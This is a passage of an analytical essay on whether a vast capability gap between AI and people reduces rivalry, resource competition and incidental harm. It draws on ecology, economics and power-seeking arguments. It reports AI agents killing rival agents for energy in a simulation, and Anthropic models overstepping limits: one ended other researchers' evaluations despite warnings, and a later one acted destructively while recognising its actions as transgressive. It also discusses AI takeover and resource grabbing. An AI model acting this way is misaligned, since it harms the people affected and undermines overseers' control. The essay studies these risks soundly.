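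He also says that we want a greater distance even from our inferiors, and that we envy them when they start to catch up. The smaller distance should still please us, only less, but he says it pains us because we compare it with the old one. One example comes from Travancore, a kingdom in southern India, where custom forbade women of the low-ranking Nadar caste to cover their breasts in front of people of higher rank. When Nadar women began to wear an upper cloth in the nineteenth century, men of higher caste attacked them. In 1859, the ruler allowed them to cover themselves as long as they did not copy the dress of higher-caste women. The cloth made the two groups look more alike, but it took no food or land from anybody.

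Large firms may behave the same way towards small ones. Kilduff and colleagues mention the "dirty tricks" campaign that British Airways admitted to in 1993. Its staff had phoned Virgin Atlantic customers to say their flights were cancelled, and had spread rumours about Virgin's head, Richard Branson. British Airways was much larger, but Virgin was also taking passengers from it, so resource competition may explain the campaign just as well as wounded pride does.

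In other cases, the person who humiliates a weaker one is really competing with somebody else. A trophy hunter doesn't regard the lion as a rival. He hangs its head on the wall for his guests, who may be hunters too. A boy who torments a much smaller classmate may want the respect of the boys who are watching. One test is whether he still does it when nobody is there. Where an audience of peers explains the cruelty, the rivalry is still between near-equals, as the no-rivalry argument requires, and the stronger party uses the weaker one as a means of competing. The argument's conclusion that the weaker party is safe still fails, because that party is harmed without being a rival.

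An audience won't account for every case, since some people are cruel in private and the pleasure Hume describes needs no onlookers. Garcia and colleagues found that competition increases near the bottom of a ranking, which suggests that people just above the lowest group may care most about keeping it below them. If that holds for castes as well as for rankings in experiments, then some of what looks like domination by people of much higher status is rivalry between near-equals.

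Status rivalry is usually strongest between near-equals, but it doesn't require them. It can persist across a large gap if the weaker party is catching up, peers are watching, or the stronger party has another reason to keep comparing itself with the weaker one.

### Would an AI care about its standing?

Slaveholders, sportswriters and airline executives are all human, and a machine may have no interest in status at all, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They say that intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance and so reproduce, which is why people tend to confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. But they argue that intelligence does not produce that wish any more than horns do, because it provides only the means to reach a goal. AI systems did not have to survive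 natural selection, so they had no need to evolve the instincts that came with it.

LeCun and Zador support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Male elephants fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate with receptive females, and male orangutans occasionally fight over mates too. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. These examples show that an intelligent animal can manage without a hierarchy. But the males' behaviour also suggests that animals seek dominance when they gain something from it, and a machine without testosterone could also have something to gain.

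LeCun returned to the orangutans in the Facebook argument that followed, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Stuart Russell had objected that a robot that only wants to fetch coffee could have reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, even with no built-in desire for power. LeCun answered that goals adopted as a means are much weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would also show domination behaviour. This inference is weak because an orangutan that lives alone has few others to dominate and little to gain by it, so we can't infer from its peaceful habits how an agent with a lot to gain would behave. Russell's objection is still compatible with LeCun and Zador's main point about status, because the harm he describes doesn't require any interest in status.

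Their argument also makes the capability gap irrelevant. On their view, intelligence does not set goals, so becoming vastly superior to people would neither give a machine the wish to be ahead of them nor remove it. A machine without that wish is therefore no safer in this respect when it is vastly superior than when it is people's equal.

A machine might acquire the wish by selection. Maarten Boudry, the philosopher who compared AIs to dogs in Human Progress, has written about this with Simon Friederich, a philosopher who worries more about AI than he does. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry 2025) accepts that AI systems already meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they vary, later versions inherit traits from earlier ones, and some do better than others because of their traits. But animals bred by humans meet these conditions as well as wild animals do.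 The paper argues that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness, and that domestication means human control over reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates, but AIs are still fully domesticated.

Domestication produces the traits that breeders select for. Boudry points to aviation, where competition between airlines has made flying safer because passengers want to arrive alive. But customers will not always want meek AIs. Someone who uses an AI to bargain or trade wants it to beat the other side, and may not notice or mind if it comes to value the other side's defeat. Boudry mentions that breeders have selected some dogs for aggression towards other animals. Macé and colleagues similarly worry that developers who select systems for outscoring others may end up with spiteful ones. Boudry also concedes that superintelligent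 AIs left to fight it out in a truly Darwinian environment "might well evolve a lust for dominance".

Imitation is another possible source. Language models learn to continue human writing, in which people boast, envy and belittle one another, so they may also learn to behave as envious people do. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that AI systems can mimic deceptive humans and that this can be worrying. But he calls it only the appearance of deception, because a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. He likewise says that a model professing undying love shows only the appearance of romantic feelings. He would presumably say the same about a model that seems envious.

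Whether an agent is envious or only imitates envy may not matter much to the victim. If the agent pays to destroy four of B's units, B is four units poorer either way. The difference matters more for prediction, because a habit copied from human writing may disappear in settings unlike those people wrote about. It is also unclear which habit a model would copy, since human writing includes both soldiers who give no thought to their generals and masters who enjoy their slaves' humiliation. A model that has learned from people to compare itself with people might even keep doing so after far surpassing them, although according to Hume a great disproportion cuts off such comparisons.

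Experiments on language models have not settled whether status rivalry requires near-equals. *neuralFOMO* has only one spiteful exchange, which cannot show whether the model would have done the same to an opponent far below it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* put language models in unequal societies but did not include the competitive type, so it does not measure how much a powerful agent cares about its lead.

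Boudry goes further and says that today's systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and that a language model without a request just sits there. Two readers disputed this in the comments on his essay. One replied that AI agents now pursue goals for longer and longer, and that he expects agents with fairly stable identities and long-term goals soon. The other pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents running on OpenAI's models. He described such systems as having "no malice, no spite, and no ego". If he is right about their motives, the attack supports Boudry's view about status, but it also shows that agents without an ego can still harm anyone who is in their way.

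### What a wider gap does

An agent that cares about rank in roughly the way people do loses most of its reason to hurt a weaker party for status as the gap between them widens. The weaker party may still resent the stronger, as Oregon State's supporters resent Arizona, but it can do less and less about it.

A gap in capability may not protect B from a status rival, partly because a more powerful A can destroy more of B's units for each one it gives up. Take again the status rival whose s is 0.5 and who gives up 1 unit to destroy 4 of B's. Suppose A becomes so powerful that giving up 1 unit destroys 400, while its interest in its lead over B drops to a hundredth of what it was, so that s is 0.005. A still accepts the offer, because an s of about 0.0025 is now enough. The gap makes B safe from this motive only if A's interest falls faster than its power to destroy grows. Nobody has measured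 whether it does, even in people.

The gap also takes time to open. Unless it makes the jump all at once, a machine that starts out less capable than people and ends up far more capable must at some point be roughly their equal, and one would expect the rivalry to be worst then. The rivalry could outlast that equality by some years. In the basketball study, teams' all-time records predicted rivalry better than their records over the last three seasons did, and Kilduff and colleagues conclude that rivalry responds slowly to recent changes. The side that had pulled ahead would then have far greater means to act on a grudge formed when the two were equals.

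If LeCun and Zador are right that AIs need not care about status, none of this will happen. But in that case the AIs' design protects people from status rivalry, and the size of the gap between people and AIs adds no protection.

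## Do a strong and a weak agent still compete for the same resources?

An AI with no interest in its standing would still need energy, metals and space for its machines. People need those things too, and may have to compete with it for them. Ecologists have studied this kind of competition for about a century. They have mostly studied animals and plants, so their work includes cases, such as barnacles, where envy can't explain the competition.

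### Using things up and keeping others out

Ecologists distinguish two kinds of competition. In *exploitation competition*, one party uses up something the other needs. Two flocks that graze the same hillside at different times of day compete this way even if they never meet. In *interference competition*, one party keeps the other away from the resource, as a dog does when it stands over a bowl and growls.

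Interference resembles a quarrel, because the dog has to notice its rival and make an effort to keep it away from the food. A large capability gap may therefore reduce interference. The dog probably won't growl at an ant, because a very weak party can take so little that guarding against it isn't worthwhile. That reason doesn't apply to exploitation, since the dog can empty the bowl without knowing that another animal was hungry.

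Plant-eating insects seldom harm each other by interference. Kaplan (2007), in *Inducible Plant Responses Linking Above- and Below-Ground Herbivory*, combined 333 observations from 145 published studies of how one such species affects another. The effect was significant in 243 observations, and usually harmful, but interference accounted for only 30 of the 243.

How much two species compete should depend on how far their *niches* overlap. A species' niche is the range of conditions it lives in and resources it uses. In the 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled creature, on the same food in the same tubes, and one of them died out. When he paired that species with a third that fed near the bottom of the tube, both survived. The principle of *competitive exclusion*, which generalises from such results, states that two species cannot live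 indefinitely on the same limited resource in the same way, because the one that does slightly better eventually replaces the other.

Competitive exclusion is easier to demonstrate in the laboratory than in the wild. *Competitive exclusion, coexistence and community structure* re-examines three well-known field cases, involving parasitic wasps, red and grey squirrels, and flatworms, and argues that competition is an unlikely explanation for any of them. In *Interspecific competition in insects*, Lawson and Hassell (1984) mention a puzzling case in which one scale insect replaced another on California's citrus trees even though food was superabundant. Shared natural enemies might explain this, but it isn't clear that the two insects had any.

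Where species do compete, the damage is often lopsided. By 1981, ecologists had found that among insects in natural conditions, cases where one species suffered badly and the other hardly at all were at least twice as common as more even cases. In Kaplan's larger collection, where researchers had measured the effect in both directions, the dominant species affected the inferior one about four times as strongly as the inferior one affected it. That figure probably exaggerates the asymmetry, because Kaplan called whichever species had the larger effect dominant. Even two evenly matched species would show some difference by chance, which this method would count as dominance.

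The no-rivalry argument assumes that rivals resemble each other. Darwin made a similar assumption when he wrote that the most closely related forms generally compete most severely. Kaplan's evidence for this is mixed. Among sap-sucking insects, species of the same genus affected each other about four times as strongly as more distant relatives did, but among leaf-chewing insects, relatedness made no significant difference. Insects as different as a beetle and a caterpillar can compete for the same plant, and people and machines can compete for electricity in the same way.

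In 64 cases where researchers had recorded the share of leaf that one insect removed, that share also did not predict how much the other insect was harmed. Kaplan's explanation is that even slight damage may cause a plant to produce toxins throughout its tissues, which then affect whatever else feeds on it. Ecologists count this as competition, but by the definitions used so far, the harm from the toxins is incidental because the first insect gets no extra leaf from it.

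### The competition equations

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra separately worked out the standard model of competition between 1926 and 1932. Let S be the number of individuals of a strong species and W the number of a weak one. Their rates of change are

dS/dt = r_S · S · (1 − (S + aW) / K_S)

dW/dt = r_W · W · (1 − (W + bS) / K_W)

Here *r* is how fast a species grows when it has plenty of room, and *K* is its carrying capacity, the number the environment can support when the other species is absent. Each strong individual takes up as much room as *b* weak ones, and each weak individual takes up as much room as *a* strong ones. A population stops changing when the bracket at the end of its equation equals zero.

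Suppose the strong species has a carrying capacity of 1,000 and the weak one a carrying capacity of 100. The weak species has no effect on the strong one (a = 0), and each strong individual displaces 0.05 of a weak one (b = 0.05). The strong species grows to 1,000 and stays there. It displaces 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 weak individuals, so the weak species settles at 100 − 50 = 50.

Now suppose the strong species finds a way to support 3,000 individuals. Each one has the same effect on the weak species as before, but the pressure is now 0.05 × 3,000 = 150, which is more than the 100 individuals the weak species could reach without competition. The weak species therefore shrinks at any population size until it dies out.

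| Number of strong individuals | Pressure on the weak species | Where the weak species settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,500 | 75 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 150 | 0 |

The decline can be slow. If the weak species can grow by 10% a year under good conditions and the strong one immediately jumps to 3,000, the weak population falls from 50 to 25 in about eight years but takes about 65 years to fall to a single individual. For most of that time, an observer would still find members of the weak species, even though its population is shrinking.

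A biologist who studied only the strong species would find no sign of competition by the removal test, because its numbers are the same with or without the weak species. Similarly, a strong person or machine could truthfully report that it had no competitors even while its consumption was causing the weaker party to die out.

This result can hold even when a is above zero. If each weak individual also displaces 0.05 of a strong one, and the strong species' carrying capacity is again 1,000, the two equations give about 997.5 strong individuals and 50.1 weak ones. The weak species has lost about half its numbers and the strong one about 0.25%. Individuals of the two species harm each other equally, so the difference comes entirely from how many there are of each. A loss of 0.25% would be hard to detect in the field, and a party that did detect it might not think it worth a fight.

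The numbers are invented, and the model is crude. It assumes that every strong individual always has the same effect, whereas real animals change their diet when food runs short. For AI, S makes more sense as the scale of the machines' activity than as a head count. But the model helps locate the disagreement about a capability gap. A more capable agent can usually support more activity, which raises S. Schmidhuber in effect claims that b will fall, because the machines will live on things that people don't use. The weaker party survives only if b × S stays below its carrying capacity. With S at 3,000, b would have to drop from 0.05 to below about 0.033 for any of the weak species to survive, and to about 0.017 for it to be as numerous as when S was 1,000.

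### Would an AI want more resources?

An AI's activity might never grow very large. The usual reason to expect that it will is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Stephen Omohundro argued for a version of this thesis in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it more generally in 2012. With more computers, an AI that wants to prove theorems can prove more of them, and an AI that wants to cure diseases can run more experiments. Both need energy and materials, so both have a reason to acquire them, although neither started out wanting them for their own sake.

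In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a mathematical model of an agent that can move resources between regions of the universe. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) describes the model. The agent tries to make the total outcome across all regions as good as possible by its own preferences. Suppose it cares only about a field of asteroids and has no preference about what happens on Earth. If it can spend 2 units of energy to get 10 units from Earth, it has 8 more to use among the asteroids. Such an agent prefers to drain a region it is indifferent to whenever the resources would do more for its goals elsewhere.

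The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such arguments show much about real AI. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates two claims that Bostrom's statement of the thesis combines, that resources are useful for many goals and that many agents would pursue them. The claim that agents would pursue them so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future is a further step. Thorstad grants that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

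He also criticises a well-known 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, roughly, keeping one's options open is best for most goals. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places in it and stay for ever in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to rank these three endings, and shutting down comes first in only two of them. In the other four, the agent should enter the room. With nine places in the room, entering would be best in nine-tenths of the rankings. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the future will also tend to accumulate resources, which harms any other agents around.

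Thorstad replies that the theorem counts possible goals but doesn't show which ones an AI is likely to have. If he had to choose between helping an old lady across the road and robbing her, exactly half of the possible rankings of those two options would favour robbery, but this doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that he would rob her. His parents and upbringing made some rankings far more likely than others, and an AI's training does the same.

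His other example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the room, so by the same count most agents should go there. If they would, we have an easy way to make AI safe. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent sees that counting sheep is much like being shut down, then counting options is a poor guide to what agents do. This seems to me a good objection to the theorem, but not to the older, simpler point that an agent with more energy can usually get more done.

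Thorstad thinks today's language models already give some evidence against the most alarming examples. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours in order to test treatments on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, for the right reasons. The answer suggests that the model understands what is wrong with the plan. It is much weaker evidence of how a powerful system would behave, since people also give the right answer to hypothetical questions and then do something else. Thorstad distinguishes understanding a moral reason from acting on it, and asks those who predict disaster to argue that AIs would fail at one or the other.

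Thorstad's objection is strongest against the direct inference from "resources are useful" to "AI will take ours". It is weaker as an argument about the effect of a large capability gap. Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because he cares about other people and about rules. If an AI cares about people as he does, its concern protects them equally well whether the gap is large or small, but nothing in the example gives an indifferent AI a reason not to take their resources.

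Pursuing resources to a catastrophic degree may not require extreme ambition. Thorstad suggests that it does when he says that most of us pursue money, few would rob a bank for it, and very few seek to control the world. In the competition equations, however, a difference in size is enough. The strong species eliminates the weak one when it grows from 1,000 to 3,000, and it need not want the whole environment or even know that the weak species is there. An agent with a vast economy might likewise consider an expansion modest even if it left people with nothing.

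### Is there enough sunlight for everyone?

Schmidhuber's answer to all this is abundance, the billion times more sunlight in space that he mentioned to The Hindu.

The arithmetic supports him. The Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight with area πR², where R is the Earth's radius. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d from the Sun to the Earth, it has spread out over a sphere with area 4πd². The Earth's share of the Sun's output is therefore

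πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, the Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. If anything, Schmidhuber's figure is too low. An AI could collect an enormous amount of the remaining light without reducing the amount that reaches the Earth.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky accepts that Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light but disputes that a superintelligence would therefore leave it to us. He imagines an AI that builds a Dyson shell, a structure that encloses the Sun and collects all its light. To leave a hole for Earth, the AI would have to give up one part in 2.2 billion of that light. Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a businessman who he says has $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77, but you cannot expect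 Arnault to send you $77 merely because he has so much more.

Yudkowsky argues that a rich man spends money if he wants to, and that his wealth explains very little about whether he wants to. Arnault presumably spends $77 on all kinds of things, and Yudkowsky says he isn't accusing him of never having done any good. Similarly, an AI with no interest in anything living on Earth would have no reason to leave the hole that lets sunlight reach the planet. An AI that did have such an interest would leave it even if the Sun were smaller. Yudkowsky puts the power of a living human body at about 100 watts, so all humans together use 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

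Soares makes a related point in *But why would the AI kill us?* about asteroids and other supplies far from people. An indifferent AI has reason to harvest the Earth if it can get more energy out than it spends, even if the Sun holds more energy than the living things on Earth, because it "can just harvest both". So it never faces the choice between supplies that the substitution test assumes.

Soares recalls, without having checked the figure recently, that burning a square metre of living things yields about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on a square metre in a day. An AI could burn them only once, so it would gain about ten days of sunlight over the same area. That is very little for an agent that expects to collect the Sun's whole output for millions of years. Soares' argument holds for any gain, however small, but it would fail if the AI wanted only a limited amount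 of energy.

Yudkowsky's simplest reason why an AI wouldn't take a few gigawatts and stop is commercial. If an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and he argues that training a system to solve harder problems also trains it to be tenacious. He compares it to the chess program Stockfish, which has no passions but fights for every pawn. Someone could write a version that gives up a pawn or two once it is sure to win, but it would be no simpler to build.

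A weakness of the chess comparison is that Stockfish needs pawns only until it wins. An AI whose only task was to cure one disease would likewise have little use for more sunlight once it had the cure. Yudkowsky answers that a system produced by training would probably have many wants, and if even one of them had no limit, the AI could always do a little better with a little more energy. He adds that an AI that preferred to do little might find it easiest to build a more active one to do its work. These are reasons to expect some AIs to keep expanding, and one might be enough, since AIs that have stopped expanding don't restrain one that hasn't. But nobody has observed a system with wants of this kind, and Thorstad would point out that a system with many wants might also have some that count against harming people.

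An AI that stopped well short of enclosing the Sun could also do great damage. Suppose it put collectors in orbit between the Sun and the Earth until they covered a tenth of the sky as seen from the Sun. If it scattered them without regard for where the Earth was, they would block about a tenth of the Earth's sunlight on average, and the planet would cool by several degrees. Leaving the Earth's light alone would require almost no sacrifice, because nine-tenths of the sky would still be free, but someone or something would have to choose to do it.

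Schmidhuber also expects AIs to move far away from people, but the location of resources counts against this. *On eating the sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth and is only eight light-minutes away. The next star is about 4.25 light-years away. An AI that went where the resources are would therefore go first to the star that people depend on. It would also have to build its first rockets and collectors with metals and energy from Earth before it could use the abundant resources in space.

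The more resources an AI has, the smaller the share it gives up by sparing people. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guesses that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone, so even a faint preference for leaving people alive could be decisive. If the Sun were smaller, that preference would have to be stronger. Schmidhuber is therefore right that abundance makes sparing people easier, but abundance does not give an AI a preference for doing so.

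### Competition today

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested what language models do when resources run out. They placed agents on a simulated grid where they gather energy, spend it on every move, and die when they have none. In the harshest test, two agents began side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Staying still cost 1 unit per turn, so an agent that did nothing would last about 20 turns. Each could share its energy, or kill the other agent and take its remaining energy.

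Agents running on GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and those on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half of them. Agents on the other five models never attacked, and those on Claude 3.5 Haiku shared their energy in 83.3% of trials. One attacker sent its victim a message that ended "No hard feelings." Judging by the message, the attacker wanted only the energy and had no interest in its victim's standing.

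The percentages are less precise than they look. All of them are consistent with six trials per model, in which case 83.3% means five attacks out of six. The instructions also listed killing other agents for their energy among the available actions, so the models did not have to think of it. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's drop as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, which the model sets aside when it is only playing. The drop could equally mean that the model continues whatever kind of story it thinks it is in. They also say that larger models were more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Pro.

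Scarcity was not always necessary for attacks. In a longer simulation with up to 60 agents, where food kept growing back, agents running on GPT-4o shared a great deal but still attacked occasionally. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. A more serious limitation here is that the two agents in the harshest test started with the same energy and powers. To test the effect of a capability gap, researchers would have to give one agent a far better way of gathering food and see whether the other starved without ever being attacked.

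Outside simulations, the clearest competition over resources for AI is over electricity. Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, need a great deal of it, and where supply is tight their operators compete with households and factories. Much of this competition is exploitation, since nobody else can use a kilowatt-hour that a data centre has used. Some of it is closer to interference, as when a company reserves grid capacity for a data centre it hasn't finished.

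The competitors, however, are still people and firms. A company buys the electricity because it expects customers to pay for what its computers produce. The AI system neither bids for the electricity nor gains anything by getting it. If a family's bill goes up, the family is competing with the company and everyone who uses its products. The relation is lopsided, as the equations would suggest, because no single household uses enough electricity to affect the company, while the company's demand may be large enough to affect every household in the area. But this capability gap is between groups of humans, and the weaker side can appeal to regulators and courts.

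### What the gap changes

The no-rivalry argument is right that the stronger agent has less reason to fight over resources as the gap widens, because the weaker one takes a smaller share of what the stronger could have. But the weaker agent still needs the same land, energy and water as before, and whether it gets them depends on how much the stronger one uses. A more capable agent can normally use more, and can get at supplies that were once out of reach.

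Greater capability can also open up supplies that the weaker party never needed. If the stronger agent moves to those and leaves the old ones alone, competition ends, as it did for Gause's *Paramecium* when its neighbour fed at the bottom of the tube. But being far more capable doesn't ensure that an agent will use new supplies, let alone give up the old ones. A large gap in capability therefore doesn't by itself protect the weaker party from resource competition. It mostly removes the weaker party's ability to contest the outcome, and an indifferent agent that would benefit from using what the weaker one lives on will take it.

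## How does an indifferent agent harm those it does not compete with?

An agent can also ruin a weaker party whose food, land and body are of no use to it. The best-known example comes from Stephen Hawking. In a 2015 question-and-answer session that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a teacher told him that classes on AI always ended up discussing evil machines like the Terminator. Hawking answered that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He said that someone running a hydroelectric project would flood an anthill in the area even though they probably don't step on ants out of hatred.

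In Hawking's example, an engineer building a dam for a green energy project floods an anthill. The ants die because they live where the water will go. The same engineer would not harm an anthill in the next valley, though he cares about it no more. The size of the project also matters, since a man digging a garden pond may miss every nest, while a reservoir covers them all. The engineer also gives the ants no weight, so he neither moves the dam nor carries the nest uphill. Because the project is meant to produce green energy, nobody can blame the deaths on bad aims. Skill doesn't help the ants either, since a worse engineer's leaking dam would have drowned fewer of them.

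The harm to the ants is incidental by the removal test, even though they and the engineer may seem to compete for the valley floor. The ants take nothing he needs, and the reservoir would hold just as much water if no ant had ever lived there. Hawking discussed competition for resources in a different answer.

### Why neglected things get worse

Suppose a dam *h* metres high brings benefits worth 80*h*, costs *h*² to build, and drowns three anthills for every metre of height. The engineer chooses *h* to make 80*h* − *h*² as large as possible. The best height is 40 metres, which gives a net benefit of 1,600 and drowns 120 anthills. He doesn't count the anthills, so he would choose 40 metres even if each metre drowned three thousand. If he then finds a better turbine that raises the benefits to 120*h*, the best height becomes 60 metres and the dam drowns 180 anthills. He does more harm because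 he has become better at his job, even though his attitude to ants hasn't changed.

Stuart Russell (2014) explains in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some variables (anything about the world that can be higher or lower) will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may strongly dislike the result.

Russell's claim needs the word "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that the claim is not obviously true of every objective. It is likely to hold when a system pushes something to an unusually high or low value, but a system that only has to reach an ordinary value may leave the rest of the world largely unchanged. For example, a factory that must make a hundred chairs a day can operate normally, but if it must make as many chairs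 as possible, it will eventually need the forest for wood.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned the idea into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, that each measure something a person values. The person's utility, U, rises with every attribute. A constraint prevents all the attributes from rising without limit, because more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person can change the world only through a robot. The robot's objective includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the robot keeps improving its score for as long as it can.

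They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's objective is at its lowest possible value. If one of these attributes were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the room this frees to raise an attribute that does count. That would increase its score, so the world would not yet have reached its final state.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. U is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four numbers may add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and quality. If the site starts out with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero, it might go through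 these stages:

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | The system's score | The designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the designer gains, because the site started with too little revenue and quality. After the second stage he loses. In the last step, the system gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being, 2 units in total, to add 0.14 to its score. The designer loses far more than he gains from this step, but the system's score doesn't include diversity or well-being.

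The designer ends up only a little worse off than he began, because in this version unmentioned attributes cannot fall below zero. A second theorem covers cases where they can fall much further. It applies if pushing the world far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The robot will then eventually take the person below any given level of utility, however low, if even one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. This holds whichever attributes the objective mentions and whatever method the robot uses.

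Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had in mind a designer whose own tool works against him, but their reasoning applies to anyone whose welfare an objective leaves out. However, the model assumes that the robot always gains from getting more, so it does not cover a machine that fetches one cup of coffee and stops. It also assumes that everything draws on a shared budget, so the robot gains by running down whatever its objective omits. That is closer to resource competition than to incidental harm.

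They also consider a robot that may waste things. It could destroy an unlimited amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny improvement in its score, so the person can be sure of not losing only by switching it off at once. This is the purer case of incidental harm, because nothing forces the neglected attribute down to its minimum. Its level is a side effect of the project and may even rise by luck, as when a new reservoir gives ducks a habitat. Such unplanned changes are dangerous for living things, which need a fairly narrow range of temperatures and clean enough air and water. A change doesn't have to be extreme to kill them.

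### Externalities and brakes

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a Facebook argument in which Russell said economists were making essentially the same point when they talked about externalities. He described an externality as something that a system damages while optimising an objective that doesn't mention it. A factory owner who counts only revenue and costs will put soot on his neighbours' washing for the same reason that the recommender lets diversity fall. Russell added that governments can measure air pollution fairly easily and tax it, but that a system's influence over what people want and believe is very hard to price.

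LeCun thought the remedy was simple. A designer can add safeguard terms to the objective at the start, and more if problems turn up later. He compared leaving them out to building a car without brakes. As an example of a later correction, he said that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because the company had given the wrong objective to a platform that was not very clever but reached billions of people for hours every day.

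Both men accept that a system may damage whatever its objective leaves out. They disagree about how much its designers will leave out and whether the designers will notice in time. LeCun is right that people can add a penalty for a harm they know about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the objective always omits something people care about. If so, adding more penalties leaves fewer things exposed but doesn't protect the rest. They also prove that frequent corrections can help, provided the robot doesn't change the world faster than people can react. That condition is harder to meet when the robot is much more capable than the people correcting it.

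### An AI agent that ended too many jobs

A small harm of this kind occurred at Anthropic, according to the system card for its AI model Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model did so in a way that took down all the similar evaluations anyone was running on the same server, despite specific warnings to be careful about this.

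The other researchers who lost their evaluations were in much the same position as the ants. They were not competing with the model for anything, and it gained nothing when their work stopped. It could have ended only the right job, presumably with a little more checking. After investigating this and other incidents, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete its users' tasks by unwanted means and was not pursuing a hidden goal. The harm was minor, and carelessness could explain it as well as indifference.

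Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with earlier models is better evidence of how a capability gap affects harm. Mythos Preview took reckless or destructive actions unusually rarely, but when it did, the consequences tended to be more dramatic than with less capable models. The company compares it to a skilled mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads harder climbs in more remote places, where the added danger can outweigh the added caution. Users also have less reason to watch a model that rarely fails, and its methods are harder for them to follow.

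Ignorance doesn't explain all such behaviour. In its card for a later model, Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively in pursuit of a user's goals. Researchers who examined its internal activity found signs that it recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them. Telling such an agent that something is off limits may therefore not be enough, because the agent must also weigh that knowledge against the benefits of going ahead.

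### When does an agent take the harmless course?

Suppose that A can complete its project in two ways. One harms B and the other doesn't, but the harmless way is worth a little less to A. Let H be the harm to B, and let c be the cost of sparing. Let *w* be the weight A gives to B, meaning how much of its own goods A would give up to save B from losing one unit. A takes the harmless course only if

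w × H > c

In the earlier example, using an empty site instead of B's would have left A 0.1 units worse off and spared B a loss of 4. With *w* at zero, the left side is 0 × 4 = 0, which is less than 0.1, so A builds on B's site. It does the same with *w* at 0.01, where the left side is 0.04, but at 0.03 the left side is 0.12 and A chooses the empty site. A switches when *w* passes c/H, or 0.025, so it has to care about B only a fortieth as much as it cares about itself.

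Now suppose the site holds a small town that would lose 4,000 units. An agent that gives the town's losses a weight of 0.01 counts this as 40 units, four hundred times what it would lose by sparing the town. Even a weight of 0.0001 is enough for the agent to spare it. A larger harm therefore gives slight concern more influence, but an agent that gives the town no weight still counts the loss as zero.

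In the rule, H is the harm A expects. An agent that never checks whether anyone lives on the site sets H to zero and builds there, regardless of how it feels about neighbours. Checking takes time and effort, which count towards the cost of sparing, so an agent with very little concern for others may not check.

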